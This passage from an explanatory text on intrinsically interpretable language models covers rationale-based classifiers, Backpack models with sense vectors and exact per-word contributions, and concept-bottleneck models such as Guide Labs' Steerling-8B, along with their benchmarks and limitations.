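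In 2020, Jain and Wallace worked with their critics Wiegreffe and Pinter on a design that trains two models separately. The first supplies importance scores for choosing a snippet of the input, and the second, a new classifier, learns from the snippets alone. Separate training doesn't reward the first model for signaling the answer through its choice of snippet, though the classifier could still exploit any regularity in how the snippets were chosen. The scores don't have to be faithful, because the claim is only that the classifier received no other input.

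Translation is a poor fit for this approach. Two words of a 200-word review may be enough to reveal its verdict, but a translation model has to use nearly all the source words at some point. It would have to select a new rationale for every output token, and it could still get information from the target prefix.

### Backpacks

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, keep graded weights and change what they multiply. In a Transformer, context mixing makes it hard to say which word a value vector represents. A Backpack gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed set of vectors, usually 16, which are the same in every sentence. Hewitt and colleagues call them sense vectors. The model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

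$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(E^\top o_i)$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense vector $\ell$ of word $j$, and the matrix $E$ contains one vector $e_y$ for each candidate token $y$. The weights are non-negative, and for each sense they sum to one over the words. An ordinary Transformer computes them from the whole context, so the model can still respond to word order and grammar. The only non-linear step after the sum is the final softmax.

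The score of each candidate is therefore an exact sum, in which sense $\ell$ of word $j$ contributes

$$\alpha_{\ell i j}\,\big(e_y \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

This is the contribution formula for a single attention head, and a single layer of self-attention is a special case of a Backpack. The advantage is that each term belongs to one word, with no context mixed in. A researcher can also see which tokens a sense vector promotes without running the model on any text. For "science", one sense promotes "fiction", another "replication" and another "settled". These senses emerged in training and aren't dictionary senses.

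Hewitt and colleagues compared Backpacks with Transformers of the same size as the network that computes the weights.

| | Backpack, 170 million parameters | Transformer, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web text (lower is better) | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Accuracy on long-distance dependencies (LAMBADA) | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| English grammar test (BLiMP) | 76.3 | 81.9 |

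The network has 37% more parameters than the Transformer it was compared with and trains more slowly. It does about as well on web text, somewhat better on two tests and clearly worse on grammar. A Transformer with the same 170 million parameters would be a stronger baseline. Perplexity depends heavily on the number of senses per word. In a smaller model with shorter training, it was 38.6 with one sense and 26.0 with 16.

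Interventions provide the best evidence that the terms mean something. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession words, such as "nurse" and "CEO", promotes gendered pronouns. On prompts like "My CEO said that", the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Setting sense 10 of the profession to zero reduced the ratio to 2.88, so sense 10 did contribute, but about half of the excess over 1 must come from elsewhere. Choosing the best reduction for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16. They also edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" to replace Apple with HP, and the model then wrote about HP's laptops.

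Even exact contributions don't measure importance, because a word can also affect the output by changing the weights on other words. Suppose a sense of "good" has a read-out of 2.0 for "happy" and normally gets a weight of 0.4, contributing 0.8. After "not good", the model might reduce that weight to 0.05. A list of contributions would then show 0.1 for "good" and perhaps nothing for "not", although "not" has lowered the score by 0.7. Hewitt and colleagues expect Backpacks to handle negation this way, by changing the weights, and SENN's contributions can miss the same kind of effect.

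Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is. They claim only that Backpacks offer a set of mechanical guarantees, which may or may not suit a given purpose. By SENN's standards, a Backpack meets P1 and P2 for the scores before the softmax, but nothing in its training enforces P3. A full context of 512 tokens also produces 8,192 terms per candidate, which is not a small number.

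Hewitt and colleagues tested the Backpack only on English and couldn't say whether it would work at larger scales. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the design to Chinese characters. A Backpack built for translation could read the source sentence and the translation so far as one sequence, so its contributions would cover both, whereas cross-attention weights cover only the source.

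### Named concepts in a language model

Concept-bottleneck language models use named concepts from the start, whereas sense vectors have no names until someone inspects them. Early versions were limited to particular tasks. In 2025, for example, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts such as sport, business and technology for sorting news. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a strict bottleneck often lowers accuracy because it discards whatever the chosen concepts don't cover. A common remedy is to add a second channel for the remaining information and train it not to duplicate the concepts.

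*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies this remedy to a general language model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Its developer, Guide Labs, used language models to tag millions of documents and condensed the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output layer, Steerling splits its hidden vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

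Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of vectors for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so every candidate token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from these three parts, and the first two split further by concept.

The split is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever is left over, so the parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept vectors were random. Guide Labs acknowledges that the split would be uninformative if most of the score came from the remainder, so it measures the share that comes from concepts, using absolute values. For Steerling, this share is 0.876.

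That figure also counts the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 2 to a score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the share would be 0.875, but only a quarter of the total would come from named concepts. The names are also imperfect. A language model rated how well the tokens promoted by a concept matched its name, and Steerling's average was 3.77 out of 5.

Guide Labs also discusses leakage, with the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing its variable, but its name would be misleading. Training counteracts leakage, partly by sometimes replacing the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels. Because the contributions belong to concepts rather than to words in the prompt, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, to find out which words mattered, with the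 model's mask token standing for an absent word.

Steerling can also amplify or suppress a concept. Negative contributions evidently matter in practice, because when a concept's contribution was subtracted from the scores, tokens that the concept had made less likely became more likely. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", so Guide Labs now subtracts only the positive contributions.

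Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from that of less training. In a separate set of smaller models, trained in pairs with and without concepts, Guide Labs found that the concepts had a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power, and concludes that the performance loss doesn't grow with scale. The fitted trends are uncertain, partly because the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, which puts the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage. Measuring the loss at 8 billion parameters would require training a second Steerling on the same data without the concepts.
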